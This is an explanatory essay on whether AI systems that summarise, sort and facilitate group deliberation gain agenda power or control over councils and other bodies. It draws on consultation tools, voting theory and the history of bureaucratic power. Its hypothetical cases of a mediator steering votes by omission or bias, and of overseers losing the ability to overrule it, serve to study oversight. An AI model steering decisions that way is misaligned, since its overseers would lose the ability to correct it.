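# Whether AI systems that mediate group deliberation gain control over the groups they serve

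## What would it mean for an AI mediator to control a group?

An AI mediator is an AI system that stands between the members of a group and does part of the work of reaching a collective decision. It may summarise what people say, route and rank their contributions, draft common positions or run the discussion. By 2026, councils, government departments, citizens' assemblies and companies were all using such software. The members keep the vote, but a vote settles only the question somebody asked, between the options somebody wrote down. Clerks and secretariats had some influence over results for that reason long before software took on any of their work. Whether an AI system in the same role controls the group depends partly on how people use it and partly on what "control" means.

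### A town budget, from question to vote

Suppose a town has £2 million of uncommitted money in next year's budget, and its council wants to hear from residents before it votes. Someone first has to write the question. If it is "Which roads should the town repair first?" rather than "How should the town spend £2 million?", residents have no natural place to ask for longer library hours. Software already helps at this stage. The OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*, a survey of cases, describes an assistant from the German startup demokratie.today that helps administrators set up online consultations.

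If four thousand residents reply to a consultation, somebody has to group the replies, remove spam and decide which comments other residents will see. The OECD reports that in a 2021 experiment on Madrid's participation platform, language software suggested proposals to residents based on their interests, grouped people with similar interests and summarised the comments on each proposal. Sorting can put a comment at a disadvantage without anyone rejecting it, for example by placing it under "other".

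Councillors will read a summary of perhaps four pages rather than 4,000 replies. In 2024 the English city of Cambridge used an AI tool to analyse residents' comments on design rules for its northern neighbourhoods and generate a report. The council's consultation team estimated that the tool saved about half the time such analysis takes.

Then someone turns the summary into options. If the council gets three packages (roads, youth services, and a mixture), it can't vote for a fourth that many residents half described but nobody wrote out. Voting theorists have proved that the order of voting can matter too. Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, which drafts statements of common ground from people's written opinions. In 2023, Helsinki used an AI simulator in discussions with residents and local businesses about what to do with three central streets.

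If people meet to discuss the packages, software can run the meeting. In 2021 the Chilean Senate and its partners brought 514 Chileans together online for three days to discuss pensions and healthcare. They used a Stanford platform whose automated facilitator, Alice, shared out speaking time and encouraged everyone to take part. The last step is the record, which staff use to see what they must carry out. Staff in Perth, Western Australia, recently began using Microsoft's Copilot assistant to help record budget workshops (Palmer, *City of Perth Knocks Back Staff Plea to Use AI*, 2026).

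An omission early in this chain can affect the later stages. If the sorting software files the library requests under "miscellaneous", the summary will probably skip them and no package will include them. A councillor could correct bad minutes of a meeting she attended, but she is unlikely to notice that a comment she never saw is missing. The risk grows when one system covers several stages. At a citizens' assembly on youth homelessness in Deschutes County, Oregon, in late 2024, for example, a single platform combined transcription, analysis of the discussion and the preparation of material.

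### How widely groups use such tools

There seems to be no census of AI mediators, so evidence of their use in 2026 comes from case collections, government records and surveys of workers. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), a joint study by the OECD and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, covers 50 cases from 22 countries. The cases span nine types of use: preparing information, "sense-making" (clustering and analysing large amounts of text), translation, transcription, virtual assistance, moderation, facilitation, simulation, and the design of whole participation platforms. Sense-making, virtual assistance and translation were the most common. Most governments adopt the tools ad hoc or in pilots, and local governments lead in adoption.

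The cases came from desk research, which would miss unpublicised uses such as a committee pasting its members' emails into a chatbot. The OECD also warns that the findings do not generalise to other uses of AI in participation. Still, the cases suggest that AI mediators are used mostly for sorting and summarising, while live facilitation remains largely experimental.

Among the well-documented cases, Britain has gone furthest with sorting. The government's Incubator for AI built Consult, which extracts themes from responses to public consultations. According to the UK government's *Innovation and prototyping*, Consult has supported 38 live consultations across 10 departments. That is a small number beside the roughly 600 consultations the government runs each year, but all central departments are to have access from 2027, subject to further testing. In July 2026 demand exceeded capacity and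 the government was running a waitlist, according to the UK government's *Consult* (2026). Officials keep control of the later stages. According to DSIT's *Consult*, a record from the UK's science and technology department, the tool runs the initial analysis, and analysts then study the data in depth and draft the response.

Some of these exercises are large and consequential. The Department for Transport has its own tool for about 55 consultations a year, each of which can draw more than 100,000 free-text responses (Horton, *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload*, 2026). Consult analysed more than 50,000 responses to a water sector review that informed the decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator (Horton, *Government-built AI ‘Consult’ Saves Thousands of Staff Days*, 2025).

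Local councils mostly use AI to take notes and draft text. Fenning's *AI in local government* (2026) analysed 101 published case studies and found particularly strong emerging use for note-taking, transcription, drafting and translation. The Local Government Association's *State of the sector* (2025) found that 83 per cent of responding councils were using or exploring generative AI. Much of this has little to do with group decisions. Minute, a transcription and summary tool that 400 people tried in 22 local authorities, is the basis of a new national service. According to MHCLG Digital's *Building Local Transcribe for local government* (2026), the service will start with housing, where the usual conversation is between one officer and one household.

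In companies, the nearest thing to a mediator is the meeting assistant, which transcribes a discussion and sends round a summary. Good figures on its use are scarce. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that in August 2026, 53 per cent of US employees used AI of any kind at work at least a few times a year, and 32 per cent at least a few times a week. A Gallup chart reproduced by the data site Voronoi puts meeting assistants and transcription tools at 12 per cent. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* makes clear that this is a share of employees who already used AI at work in the second quarter of 2025. Those employees were then about 40 per cent of the workforce, so roughly one US employee in twenty used such a tool. The share has probably risen since. It also leaves out people who didn't use an assistant themselves but attended a meeting that a colleague's assistant summarised. They matter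 as much as the users to the question of who shapes a group's decisions.

### Agenda power and real authority

The town's mediator may have agenda power even though it casts no vote. Agenda power is the ability to shape a decision by choosing the question, the options, their order or the information.

The idea owes much to a dispute about power in American cities. Around 1960 the political scientist Robert Dahl studied power in New Haven, Connecticut, by tracking whose proposals succeeded in decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. Scholars who used this method tended to find that power was widely spread. In *Two Faces of Power*, Bachrach and Baratz (1962) replied that the method misses a second kind of power. Besides winning an open contest over something like a budget, people can exercise power by preventing contests, which they do by limiting public debate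 to issues that threaten nobody important. Researchers who study only votes will miss this because the excluded issues never reach a vote. Bachrach and Baratz later called the practice "nondecision-making".

Their definition does not require a plot. In a passage that the course provider FutureLearn quotes, a person or group has power to the extent that it raises barriers to the public airing of conflicts, "consciously or unconsciously". Software that files the library requests under "miscellaneous" raises such a barrier. (Whether the power then belongs to the software, its maker or the council officer who chose it is a separate matter.)

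Debnam (1975) raised a serious objection to the concept of "nondecision" in *Nondecisions and Power*. He argued that it lumps together issues that somebody covertly suppressed and issues that never surfaced because of a general bias in how the community works, and that it had not become a useful tool of analysis. The objection is strong for New Haven, since nobody can list the proposals that residents never made. It is weaker for an AI mediator because the 4,000 replies exist as text before the software processes them, so a researcher can count how many mention the library and check whether the summary does. But the objection applies fully at the framing stage, where a narrow question keeps residents from writing such comments in the first place.

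Agenda power explains how a mediator could shape what councillors vote on, but not why councillors, who are free to ignore the summary, would go along. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) provides the standard distinction between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which is effective control over decisions. In its model, a superior and a subordinate each try to learn which of several projects is worth doing, and they succeed with probabilities E and e respectively. A superior who knows the answer picks the project. If only the subordinate knows, the superior does better to accept the subordinate's proposal than to guess, provided that their interests overlap enough. So the subordinate in effect decides with probability (1 − E) × e.

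In an invented example, if the town's councillors form their own view on a fifth of the budget lines (E = 0.2) and the mediator has a usable proposal on nine lines in ten (e = 0.9), the mediator's proposal settles 72 per cent of the lines, even though the councillors cast every vote. The model is an imperfect fit because its subordinate has interests, while the mediator may only tend to favour some proposals over others. But the result depends on who has the information. Aghion and Tirole list conditions that affect a subordinate's real authority, including overload, urgency and reputation. All three apply to a council with thousands of replies, a legal deadline and a tool that has worked well before. They also see a benefit, which is that a subordinate with more real authority shows more initiative. For the town, that could mean proposals that nobody would otherwise have had time to prepare.

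### Influence, control and accumulation

Three easily conflated claims each need their own evidence: that the mediator influences decisions, that it controls them, and that its control accumulates.

A mediator influences a group if the group would have decided something else without it, or the same thing by a different margin. To show this, a researcher needs a comparison group. For example, twenty panels of residents could get the same £2 million question and the same 4,000 replies, with ten panels also getting an AI's summary and the other ten a clerk's. If the mediator measurably shifts the decision, that is steering, whether or not anyone intended it. Clerks steer too, so a difference between the two sets of panels would show only that the AI and the clerk steer differently. To measure how far either one moved the decision, the researcher would also need panels that read the replies themselves.

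The water review had no such comparison, at least in the published account. Consult processed more than 50,000 responses and the government decided to abolish Ofwat, but it is unclear whether analysis by hand would have led to a different decision. A test on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures comes closer. Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation* reports that the tool closely matched human reviewers, with an F1 score of 0.76 (a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both wrongly assigned and missed themes), and had a negligible effect on how the themes ranked. This is reassuring about how the tool sorts responses, but the test compared themes rather than decisions. The OECD adds that the tool struggled to identify missing themes and that analysts wanted more control over some of the steps.

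Control is a much stronger claim than influence. It means the members could not easily have decided otherwise. A high rate of agreement does not establish control, because a council that adopts the mediator's draft every year may be captive to it or may just like the drafts, and the voting record would be the same. The two cases differ in what happens when somebody tries to overrule the mediator. If a councillor asks for a fourth package or the original replies and gets them by the afternoon, the mediator had influence but little control, even if her amendment then loses on its merits. It starts to make sense to speak of control if nobody can produce them before the deadline, or if her colleagues cannot judge her amendment because they know only the draft.

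Perth provides a small real example, with mixed results. Staff were short of people and asked to extend Copilot from workshops to the meetings of three committees. Councillors voted against this by five to four, which shows that they could refuse the tool. Deputy lord mayor David Goncalves had also proposed letting members check confidential recordings or transcripts, but that failed by seven votes to two. Palmer reports that staff had advised that these were "working materials" to which councillors had no automatic legal right. Copilot had little to do with that failure, which resulted from the law, the administration's reading of it and the other councillors' votes.

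The evidence is harder to interpret when nobody tries to overrule the mediator. Members who never learn of the library requests will not propose an amendment about them, so a mediator may control the agenda without leaving any failed motions to count. Researchers can test for this themselves, for instance by deleting a popular theme from a summary and checking whether anyone notices in time. In the Scottish test, the median review time was 23 seconds. Such quick reviews save time, but they raise the question of how many deliberate omissions a reviewer would catch.

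Accumulation means growth over repeated use, either in the mediator's power to steer or in the difficulty of overruling or replacing it. A single measurement can't show growth, so the town would have to run the same test in its first, third and fifth budget rounds. It would also have to note the software version each time, since a vendor's update could change the steering even if the council's habits stayed the same. Counts of users can't replace these tests. Consult's 38 consultations show that more decisions pass through the tool, but not whether its influence on any one of them has grown.

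A mediator could plausibly accumulate control through reliance, the share of choices that follow its output without independent checking. The OECD lists overreliance both as an operational risk and as a challenge for governments, so reliance is worth measuring. A mediator could also accumulate control as the alternatives to it disappear. Goncalves told the Perth council that it could do things the "traditional way" and hire a minute-taker. That is easy while the city still has people who know the job, but it would be harder after ten years without them.

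None of these claims requires an AI that wants power. An AI can steer a group through a regular tendency in its output, such as dropping topics that few people raise. Overruling it can become harder because of deadlines and staff cuts unrelated to the software's inner workings. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that people can lose it without any AI gaining it. On that definition, the councillors have lost some control if they meant to fund what residents most wanted and a faulty summary led them to fund something else, even if they could have rejected the summary at any time.

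## How much can an agenda setter decide when everyone still votes?

An agenda setter decides which proposals a group votes on and in what order. Voting theorists usually picture her as a person who knows what she wants, and they ask how much of it she can get when the members still cast every vote. Depending on the rules and the members' preferences, she may get nothing or everything.

### Three options and three winners

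Suppose three of the town's councillors must choose a single use for the £2 million: roads, youth services or the library. Adams ranks them in that order. Baker prefers youth services, then the library, then roads. Clarke prefers the library, then roads, then youth services.

In a straight vote between two options, roads beat youth services (Adams and Clarke), youth services beat the library (Adams and Baker), and the library beats roads (Baker and Clarke). Each councillor's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences go round in a circle. Theorists call this a voting cycle. If the council votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the order decides everything:

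| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youth services or library | Youth services | Youth services or roads | Roads |
| Roads or library | Library | Library or youth services | Youth services |
| Roads or youth services | Roads | Roads or library | Library |

The option that enters last wins, so a clerk who wants the library only has to hold it back.

The table assumes sincere voting, which means that each councillor votes for whichever of the two options she prefers. In the bottom row, Adams has a reason to vote differently, because she can see that roads will lose to the library in the second vote. If she votes for youth services instead, they win the first vote and then beat the library, so she gets her second choice rather than her last. If all three councillors vote strategically like this, the order still determines the result. Holding back the library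 until the second vote produces youth services, holding back roads produces the library, and holding back youth services produces roads. A clerk who expects strategic voting can therefore still choose the result, but needs a different order than under sincere voting.

### McKelvey's theorem

In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that cycles are close to universal once a choice has two or more dimensions, such as how much to spend on roads and how much on the library. Feld, Grofman and Miller restate the result in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (1989). Each possible policy is a point in a space, and each member prefers points closer to her own ideal. A chain of majority votes leads from any point to any other unless some point is unbeaten, which almost never happens.

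*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) relaxes the assumption about preferences, requiring only that they be continuous and that no two members' preferences coincide locally. The chain of votes can even end at an option that every member likes less than some available alternative.

The chain of votes can be short. Suppose that Adams, Baker and Clarke each care only about money for their own ward, and that the current plan gives their wards £700,000, £700,000 and £600,000. The setter wants to favour Adams's ward. She first proposes £900,000 for Adams's ward, £1.1 million for Baker's and nothing for Clarke's. Adams and Baker vote for this, and it passes. She then proposes £1.9 million for Adams's ward, nothing for Baker's and £100,000 for Clarke's. This passes with votes from Adams and Clarke, which leaves Adams's ward with 95 per cent of the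 money.

The theorem's assumptions favour the setter. She knows every member's preferences and may make any number of proposals, however different. The existing policy enters the voting at the start. Members vote sincerely, even when they hardly care which of two options wins. Feld and colleagues point out that McKelvey recognised most of these limitations but did not explore them. The ward example depends on Baker voting sincerely. She would not have voted for her £1.1 million if she had foreseen what would follow.

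In the 1980s, the political scientist William Riker coined the term "heresthetic" for the wider craft of arranging a choice so that what people already want produces the result the manipulator is after, unlike rhetoric, which tries to change what they want. A manipulator can do this by controlling the order of votes or by adding a new dimension to the choice. For example, someone facing a solid majority for roads could ask which roads, and that might split the majority.

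### Take it or leave it

Groups often vote yes or no on a single proposal, and few vote through long chains of them. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models the single-proposal case with a setter who alone can make a proposal and wants to spend as much as possible. If the voters reject the proposal, spending reverts to a level the law has already fixed.

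The median voter is the one in the middle when voters are ordered by how much they want to spend. In a simple example, she wants 50, dislikes overspending and underspending equally, and knows that spending will be 20 if the proposal fails. Since 20 is 30 below what she wants, she will accept anything up to 80, which is 30 above. The setter can therefore pass 80, because everyone who wants more than the median voter also prefers 80 to 20, and together with her they form a majority. (The model assumes that an indifferent voter votes yes.) The setter could pass 100 if rejection left spending at 0, but only 60 if it left spending at 40.

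With preferences of this shape, the setter gets twice the median voter's ideal budget, minus the fallback, so a lower fallback means a bigger budget. Once the fallback reaches 50, no larger budget can win a majority, and she does best to propose no change. Romer and Rosenthal concluded that a "zero-base" review, in which a programme's budget starts again from nothing, may strengthen the agency that runs the programme, since legislators will approve a large budget rather than lose a programme they value. They also saw a practical advantage in controlled agendas, which always produce a decision, while open majority voting may have no stable result.

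Oregon's school budgets offered a way to test the model. A district could raise a certain amount without asking voters but needed their approval for anything more. That amount, which was the fallback if voters said no, depended on what the district had spent in 1916, increased by 6 per cent a year. Fallbacks therefore varied widely for reasons that had little to do with what residents wanted half a century later. In many districts the fallback was too low to run the schools, and some closed their schools for several months after voters rejected a budget.

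Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, analysed 111 Oregon districts that held budget votes in 1971. They estimated that a district needed a fallback of about $211 per student to keep its schools open. Districts with fallbacks just below that amount proposed budgets 14.3 per cent larger than districts just above it, after allowing for income, tax costs and family size. Given the standard error, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 25 per cent, but its direction fits the model.

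In the same data, voters' lack of information had, if anything, a bigger effect. The state gave districts an average of $229 per student, and voters behaved as if this money did not exist. They approved local taxes on top of it, and proposed spending was about 30 per cent higher as a result. The fallback also looked worse to them than it was. A setter who gains this much from what voters overlook has less need to arrange the order of votes.

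School officials were not expert strategists, though. Only 69 of the 111 districts passed a budget at the first attempt. In *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979), Romer and Rosenthal had shown that a setter with several attempts should propose a high budget first and lower it after a defeat. Ladha and colleagues found little sign of this strategy. Of the 42 districts that lost the first vote, 16 proposed the same amount again and three proposed a larger one.

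Comparisons between districts can always reflect unmeasured differences, so a later change in the law is useful evidence. From 1987 to 1990, Oregon guaranteed each district at least the previous year's spending in cash terms if voters rejected its proposal. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, found that this "safety net" sharply limited the use of the fallback as a threat. However, not all setters propose the largest budget voters would accept. In a study of 544 New York districts, Romer, Rosenthal and Munley found that large districts behaved more like budget-maximisers, while small ones proposed budgets closer to what the median voter wanted.

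### Voters who look ahead

An obvious defence against Baker's mistake in the ward example is to think about the next vote before casting this one. For a long time theorists thought this defence worked reasonably well. In 1984 Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast studied a setter who must fix her whole list of proposals in advance, facing voters who look ahead. They proved that she cannot reach any option that the existing policy "covers". One option covers another if it beats that option and everything that option beats. Ordeshook and Schwartz (1987), in *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, objected that Congress and many committees use other kinds of agenda, and that in models that allow for them a setter has more influence, even over voters who look ahead.

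Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) posed a stronger challenge in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*. In their model, the setter proposes a change to the current policy in each of a fixed number of rounds, and a majority accepts or rejects it. She sees each result before making her next proposal, and the policy standing after the last round takes effect. Voters know what she wants and foresee everything that follows from each vote, and she can't commit to later proposals in advance. Given enough rounds, she still gets her favourite outcome from any starting point, provided that the choice is "manipulable".

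A choice is manipulable if, for any policy except her favourite, the setter can propose another that both she and a majority strictly prefer.

The three-ward example shows why foresight fails to protect the voters. Adams's and Baker's wards again start with £700,000 each and Clarke's with £600,000, with two rounds left and money moving in steps of £1,000. If the first proposal fails, the setter will use the last round to buy one more vote as cheaply as possible. Clarke's vote costs the least, so the setter will offer Clarke's ward £601,000 and Adams's ward £1,399,000, leaving Baker's ward with nothing.

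Baker and the setter can both work this out, so the setter first proposes £1 million each for Adams's and Clarke's wards and nothing for Baker's. Baker votes for it. Once it passes, hers is the cheapest vote to win in the last round, and the setter gives her ward £1,000 and Adams's ward the other £1,999,000. None of the voters has made a mistake. Baker's ward gets very little, but it would have got nothing if she had voted no in the first round.

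An earlier version of the paper, *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022), gives an example with four policies. The setter ranks them w, x, y, z from best to worst, and the group starts at z. Three voters have rankings that produce a cycle. In one equilibrium, the setter proposes y, then x, then w, and each proposal passes, even though all three voters prefer z to w. They cannot keep z, because if it were still in place in the last round, the setter would propose y and two of the three would vote for it.

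The result no longer holds if the majority's preferences change so that x beats w. The only policy the setter prefers to x is w, and no majority will vote to move from x to w, so the choice is no longer manipulable. In the paper's example, a setter who starts from z now ends at x, however many rounds she has. Voters know that if z is still in place in the last round, she will propose x because it is the best she can get, so they refuse any earlier proposal that would lead to w. She would do better if she could commit in advance to proposing w and then y, because voters would accept w for fear of ending up with y.

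Ali and colleagues show that in the standard spatial model, choices are almost always manipulable with three or more dimensions and typically not with one or two. If the setter can add side payments, any choice in which no single voter has a veto is manipulable, and under simple majority rule she needs only three rounds. Because added dimensions can make a choice manipulable, she has a reason to tie a simple question to several others. A town that votes separately on the road budget is safer than one that votes on roads, youth services, the library and ward grants as a package.

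Deadlines also strengthen the agenda setter. In earlier models where the group could reopen the question indefinitely, the setter had much less power. A council that must set its budget by a legal date cannot keep reopening the question.

### A flying club and some experiments

These theorems cover people who calculate perfectly or not at all, and real committees fall somewhere in between. Plott and Levine, who wrote *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), came to the problem as members of a large flying club that was about to choose its fleet of aircraft. They had preferences about the planes and a chance to shape the agenda. Earlier discussions had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred. Members held strong and conflicting opinions, and the club would meet once and decide by majority vote.

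A meeting can't vote on a few hundred fleets two at a time, so it has to narrow them down with broader questions, such as how many planes to have. Each question sorts the options into groups, and how they are grouped can decide the result, just as the order of the votes did. Suppose the three councillors keep their original rankings and each votes for the group that contains her favourite. If the first question is "roads or a public service?", services win, and youth services then beat the library. If it is "young people or everyone?", roads and the library remain, and the library wins. If it is "the library or something else?", roads win. Software that groups residents' comments into themes could have a similar effect if officials turn the themes into questions.

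Plott and Levine concluded that, within a range of circumstances, it appears possible to control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda. They wrote that the limits of that range and the exact principles behind the agenda's influence were not yet known.

*Committee Decisions Under Alternative Procedural Rules* (Kormendi and Plott, 1980) studied committees under ordinary majority rule and under a "closed rule", which restricts members' power to amend a proposal. In all cases, the "core" predicted the committee's choice fairly well. The core is the set of options that no group of members with the power to replace them would want to replace. Where such options exist, committees tend to choose something near them, so an agenda setter has little influence over the outcome unless the procedure changes which members can replace which options.

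In *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, Plott and Merlob ran experiments in which a designer used subcommittees, chairpersons and voting rules to move a group's decision towards the designer's own preferences. The core again predicted the result accurately, and the participants thought the mechanism was fair. This suggests that participants' satisfaction with the process, which organisers of consultations like to report, is very weak evidence that nobody steered them.

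### Where the setter's power runs out

The firmest limit on an agenda setter is an option that would beat every other in a head-to-head vote. If it gets onto the agenda and members vote sincerely, it wins whatever the order of the votes. Such an option exists whenever the choices lie along a single line and each member prefers points nearer to her own ideal. The median voter's favourite then beats everything else. *Group Decision Making over Multidimensional Objects of Choice* (Grofman and Feld, 1992) traces this result to the economist Duncan Black. The setter in the Oregon model had to keep the median voter's favourite off the ballot because she couldn't have beaten it by reordering the votes.

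That makes the right to propose more important than the right to vote. If a councillor can amend 80 down to 50, the setter loses the extra 30, so open amendment is an obvious safeguard. Adams, Baker and Clarke could not amend the proposal in the ward example, and in the model of Ali and colleagues, every proposal must likewise go through the setter.

A rival setter could have much the same effect as an amendment. If one official proposes 80, another can propose 70, which the median voter prefers, and the first must then offer something even closer to 50. Romer and Rosenthal left open whether competition would bring the outcome all the way to the median or leave setters with some monopoly power. Feld and colleagues cite later work by McKelvey in which several kinds of competition led to outcomes near the centre of opinion.

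Even a setter with sole control of the agenda can move a group toward the centre of opinion more easily than away from it. Feld and colleagues measure this using a circle called the "yolk". On a map of the members' ideal points, the yolk is the smallest circle that touches every line with no more than half of the points on either side. It is small when opinion balances around a centre. The setter can bring the group to any point closer to the yolk's centre than its current position in at most two votes. Moving outward is much slower, because each vote can increase the group's distance from that centre by at most twice the yolk's radius.

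For example, if the radius is 1 and current policy lies 10 from the centre, one vote can move the group to at most 12 from the centre. If custom also forbids proposals more than 6 away from current policy, the limit falls to about 10.6. The order of voting can also restrict the setter. Anglo-American parliamentary procedure normally puts the existing policy in the final vote, so she can do no better than her favourite among the options that beat it, as in the take-it-or-leave-it case.

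Knowing what the setter wants helps voters less than one might expect. The voters in the school-budget model could know that the superintendent wanted more money and still prefer a budget of 80 to one of 20. Baker understood the setter's plan completely. This knowledge is more useful when the setter has information that voters lack. *Monopoly Agenda Control and Asymmetric Information* (Banks 1990) studies a setter who alone knows what will happen if the proposal fails. Her proposal then gives voters a clue about the fallback, but they need to know what she wants in order to interpret it.

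### A mediator without a goal

The setter in these models has a goal for the town's budget and chooses proposals to reach it. An AI mediator that summarises replies or drafts options may have no such goal. How much of the theory would still apply?

The take-it-or-leave-it model's account of voters applies whether or not the software has preferences of its own. A median voter who wants 50 and faces a fallback of 20 will accept anything between 20 and 80, regardless of who wrote it or why. Suppose people who want more spending write longer replies, and the software gives longer replies more weight. If its drafts come out 15 too high as a result, the council will vote on 65 and pass it every year, just as it would if the software had a preference for higher spending. With a fallback of 40, the same draft would fail. In this model, a vote blocks a biased draft only when the bias is larger than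 the gap between what the median voter wants and the fallback.

The bias resembles a preference only up to a point, because it doesn't adapt to the fallback. A setter with a goal would notice the fallback of 20 and propose 80. The software would still propose 65, and it would keep proposing 65 with a fallback of 40, even though that proposal would lose. A fixed bias is also easier to correct once someone has measured it, since the council can subtract 15.

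Control through the order of votes depends much more on strategy. If a mediator always lists options by the number of comments they drew, its list may well decide the winner when there is a cycle, but it will favour roads in one year and the library in another, depending on the councillors' rankings. To push repeatedly in one direction, a mediator must know those rankings and plan how to use them. McKelvey's theorem therefore gives little reason to expect a mediator without a goal to lead a council step by step to a distant point.

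The result about setters who adapt could apply to software, even though it involves foresight and several rounds of play, because the setter's own part can be very simple. Ali and colleagues show that she can get her way with a "greedy" rule. In each round she proposes her favorite among the policies that a majority prefers to the current one, as if no further rounds were coming. Software could follow this rule without wanting anything, because a fixed measure of quality could take the place of the setter's preferences. It would generate drafts, predict which of them a majority would accept over the present text, and propose the one that scores highest on that measure.

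The theorem applies only if the software can also predict accurately, the group holds several binding votes, and no one else can make proposals. A tool that sorts consultation replies for officials meets none of these conditions. Systems that redraft a common position after each round of members' reactions come closer, though members can usually reject the final text or write their own.

The yolk suggests which of a mediator's biases would meet least resistance. A group is easy to move towards the middle of its members' views, so a mediator that favours moderate compromises would seldom lose a vote because of that bias. One that favours an extreme would lose more often, at least when opinion has a clear centre. This resistance doesn't protect the group against omissions. If nobody has put library hours on the ballot, the councillors' votes on roads and youth services can't show that the library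 would have beaten both.

When the setter has no aims, voters also lose a way to judge its proposals. Oregon's residents knew that a school superintendent probably wanted a larger budget and could take that into account when reading a proposal. A councillor cannot similarly guess which way a summary leans, and the company that built the software may not know either. But the people around the software still have goals. An official who wants the roads package, and who can rewrite the instructions and rerun the tool until the draft suits her, is an ordinary agenda setter, and the theorems apply to her unchanged.

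## Did staffs gain power over the bodies they served?

Models of voting describe what an agenda setter could achieve under given rules. Clerks, secretariats and government departments have prepared other people's decisions for centuries, and their record gives some idea of how much power such staffs gain in practice. The measured cases are mixed, although the best-known writers on the subject expected staffs to end up in charge.

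### The expert and the amateur

The German sociologist Max Weber compared a politician facing a trained official to a dilettante facing an expert. In *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920, he argued that this held whether the official's master was a king, a parliament or a people with the right to hold referendums and remove officials. Officials know their subject, and from the files they also know what was decided before, who objected and what happened next. They can protect that knowledge by keeping the files secret. Weber thought they would naturally prefer a badly informed parliament.

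Weber did not think that being indispensable was enough to give officials power, though. He pointed out that slave-owning economies could not do without their slaves, yet the slaves had no power. By the same reasoning, a finance officer whose council can't produce a budget without her controls it only if she can use that dependence to get decisions the members would not otherwise make. As a remedy, Weber proposed in 1918 that Germany's parliament have a right of inquiry, so that members could learn what officials knew without relying on the officials' goodwill.

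Robert Michels took a gloomier view in *Political Parties* (1911), which drew mainly on the German Social Democrats, a party that believed in democracy. If a few people came to run even that party, he reasoned, the same would happen anywhere. Thousands of members cannot meet to settle every question, so they appoint officers. The officers get good at the work and control the party's funds and newspapers, and most members are glad to let them run things. After some years the officers treat their posts as their own. They can get their way by threatening to resign, because nobody else knows how to do the job. Michels was writing about leaders, many of them elected, but most of these steps would apply equally to a paid secretary who stays for twenty years.

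*Union Democracy* (1956), by Lipset, Trow and Coleman, describes one exception to Robert Michels's "iron law of oligarchy". In the American printers' union, two permanent parties competed for office and members regularly voted their leaders out. The losing party still had people who knew how to run the union, so the winners could not claim to be irreplaceable.

William Niskanen, an economist who had worked at the Pentagon, put the case against officials into mathematical form in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). In his model, a bureau offers its sponsor a certain output for a certain budget, and wants the largest possible budget. The bureau knows what the output costs, but the sponsor knows only how much it values the output.

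Suppose the town values the first weekly hour of library opening at £100, and each further hour at £1 less than the one before. An hour costs £60 to provide. The council does best with 40 hours, which are worth about £3,200 to it and cost £2,400. But if the library service can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it will propose 80 hours for £4,800. The council has no reason to refuse, because 80 hours are worth about that much to it, but the loss on the extra 40 hours cancels almost all the gain from the first 40. When value falls steadily and each hour costs the same, as here, the bureau produces twice the best amount. To get 40 hours for £2,400, the council would need both to know the cost and to have the right to make a counter-offer.

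Critics objected that officials care less about the total budget than about the money left over after the work is done, which they can spend as they like. Niskanen later accepted this. Under his revised model, bureaus are less likely to overproduce and more likely to be wasteful, but they keep their advantage in information.

### How members can keep control

Legislatures can fight back with hearings and threats to funding, as Congress did at the end of the 1970s against the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer-protection agency. Barry Weingast and Mark Moran (1983) argued that the agency had never been out of control, contrary to what many people thought at the time. It had pursued the aggressive cases that its Senate subcommittee wanted, until the subcommittee's membership changed and the new members wanted something else. Weingast and Moran found that the agency's mix of cases followed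 the subcommittee's politics.

More generally, they argued that legislators who hold few hearings and rarely cut an agency's budget may have lost control of it, or may control it so well that it anticipates their wishes and gives them nothing to punish. The two situations look alike from outside. Terry Moe replied in 1987 that the theory neglected presidents and the agency's own leaders, and that it fitted the commission's history badly. His criticism weakens the case for congressional dominance, but a scarcity of hearings and budget cuts is still hard to interpret.

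Legislators find it hard to punish an agency after it departs from an agreement if they disagree among themselves. Suppose the House wants to spend 40 on a programme, the Senate wants 60, and they settle on 50. An agency that quietly moves the figure to 58 can get away with it, because the Senate prefers 58 to 50 and will block any attempt to restore the agreement. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, in two articles in the late 1980s, argued that legislators guard against this in advance by controlling procedure. They require agencies to announce their plans, hear objections and give reasons. The people whom a plan would hurt then have time to complain, and legislators learn about a problem before the plan takes effect, without having to watch the agency themselves.

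Both sides have a coherent story, and theory alone can't settle how much power staffs really get.

### Supreme Court clerks

Each justice of the US Supreme Court can hire up to four law clerks (the chief justice can hire five). They are usually recent graduates who stay for one year. They review petitions from people who want the Court to hear their case, write memos on the merits and produce first drafts of opinions.

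A conservative justice may hire conservative clerks, so a match between clerks' politics and justices' votes is weak evidence that clerks influence those votes. *Legal Rasputins?* (Bonica, Chilton and colleagues, 2019) instead compares the change in each justice's votes from one term to the next with the change in the average politics of her clerks. Justices typically choose their clerks well before the job starts, so a new group of clerks reflects what the justice thought a term or more earlier. If her views then shift in a way she did not foresee, she cannot have picked those clerks to match. The comparison also allows for swings that affected the whole Court and for each justice's long-term drift.

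They measured the clerks' politics from campaign donations, which they could find for 72 per cent of the 1,599 clerks. The 66,209 votes came from cases decided between 1960 and 2009.

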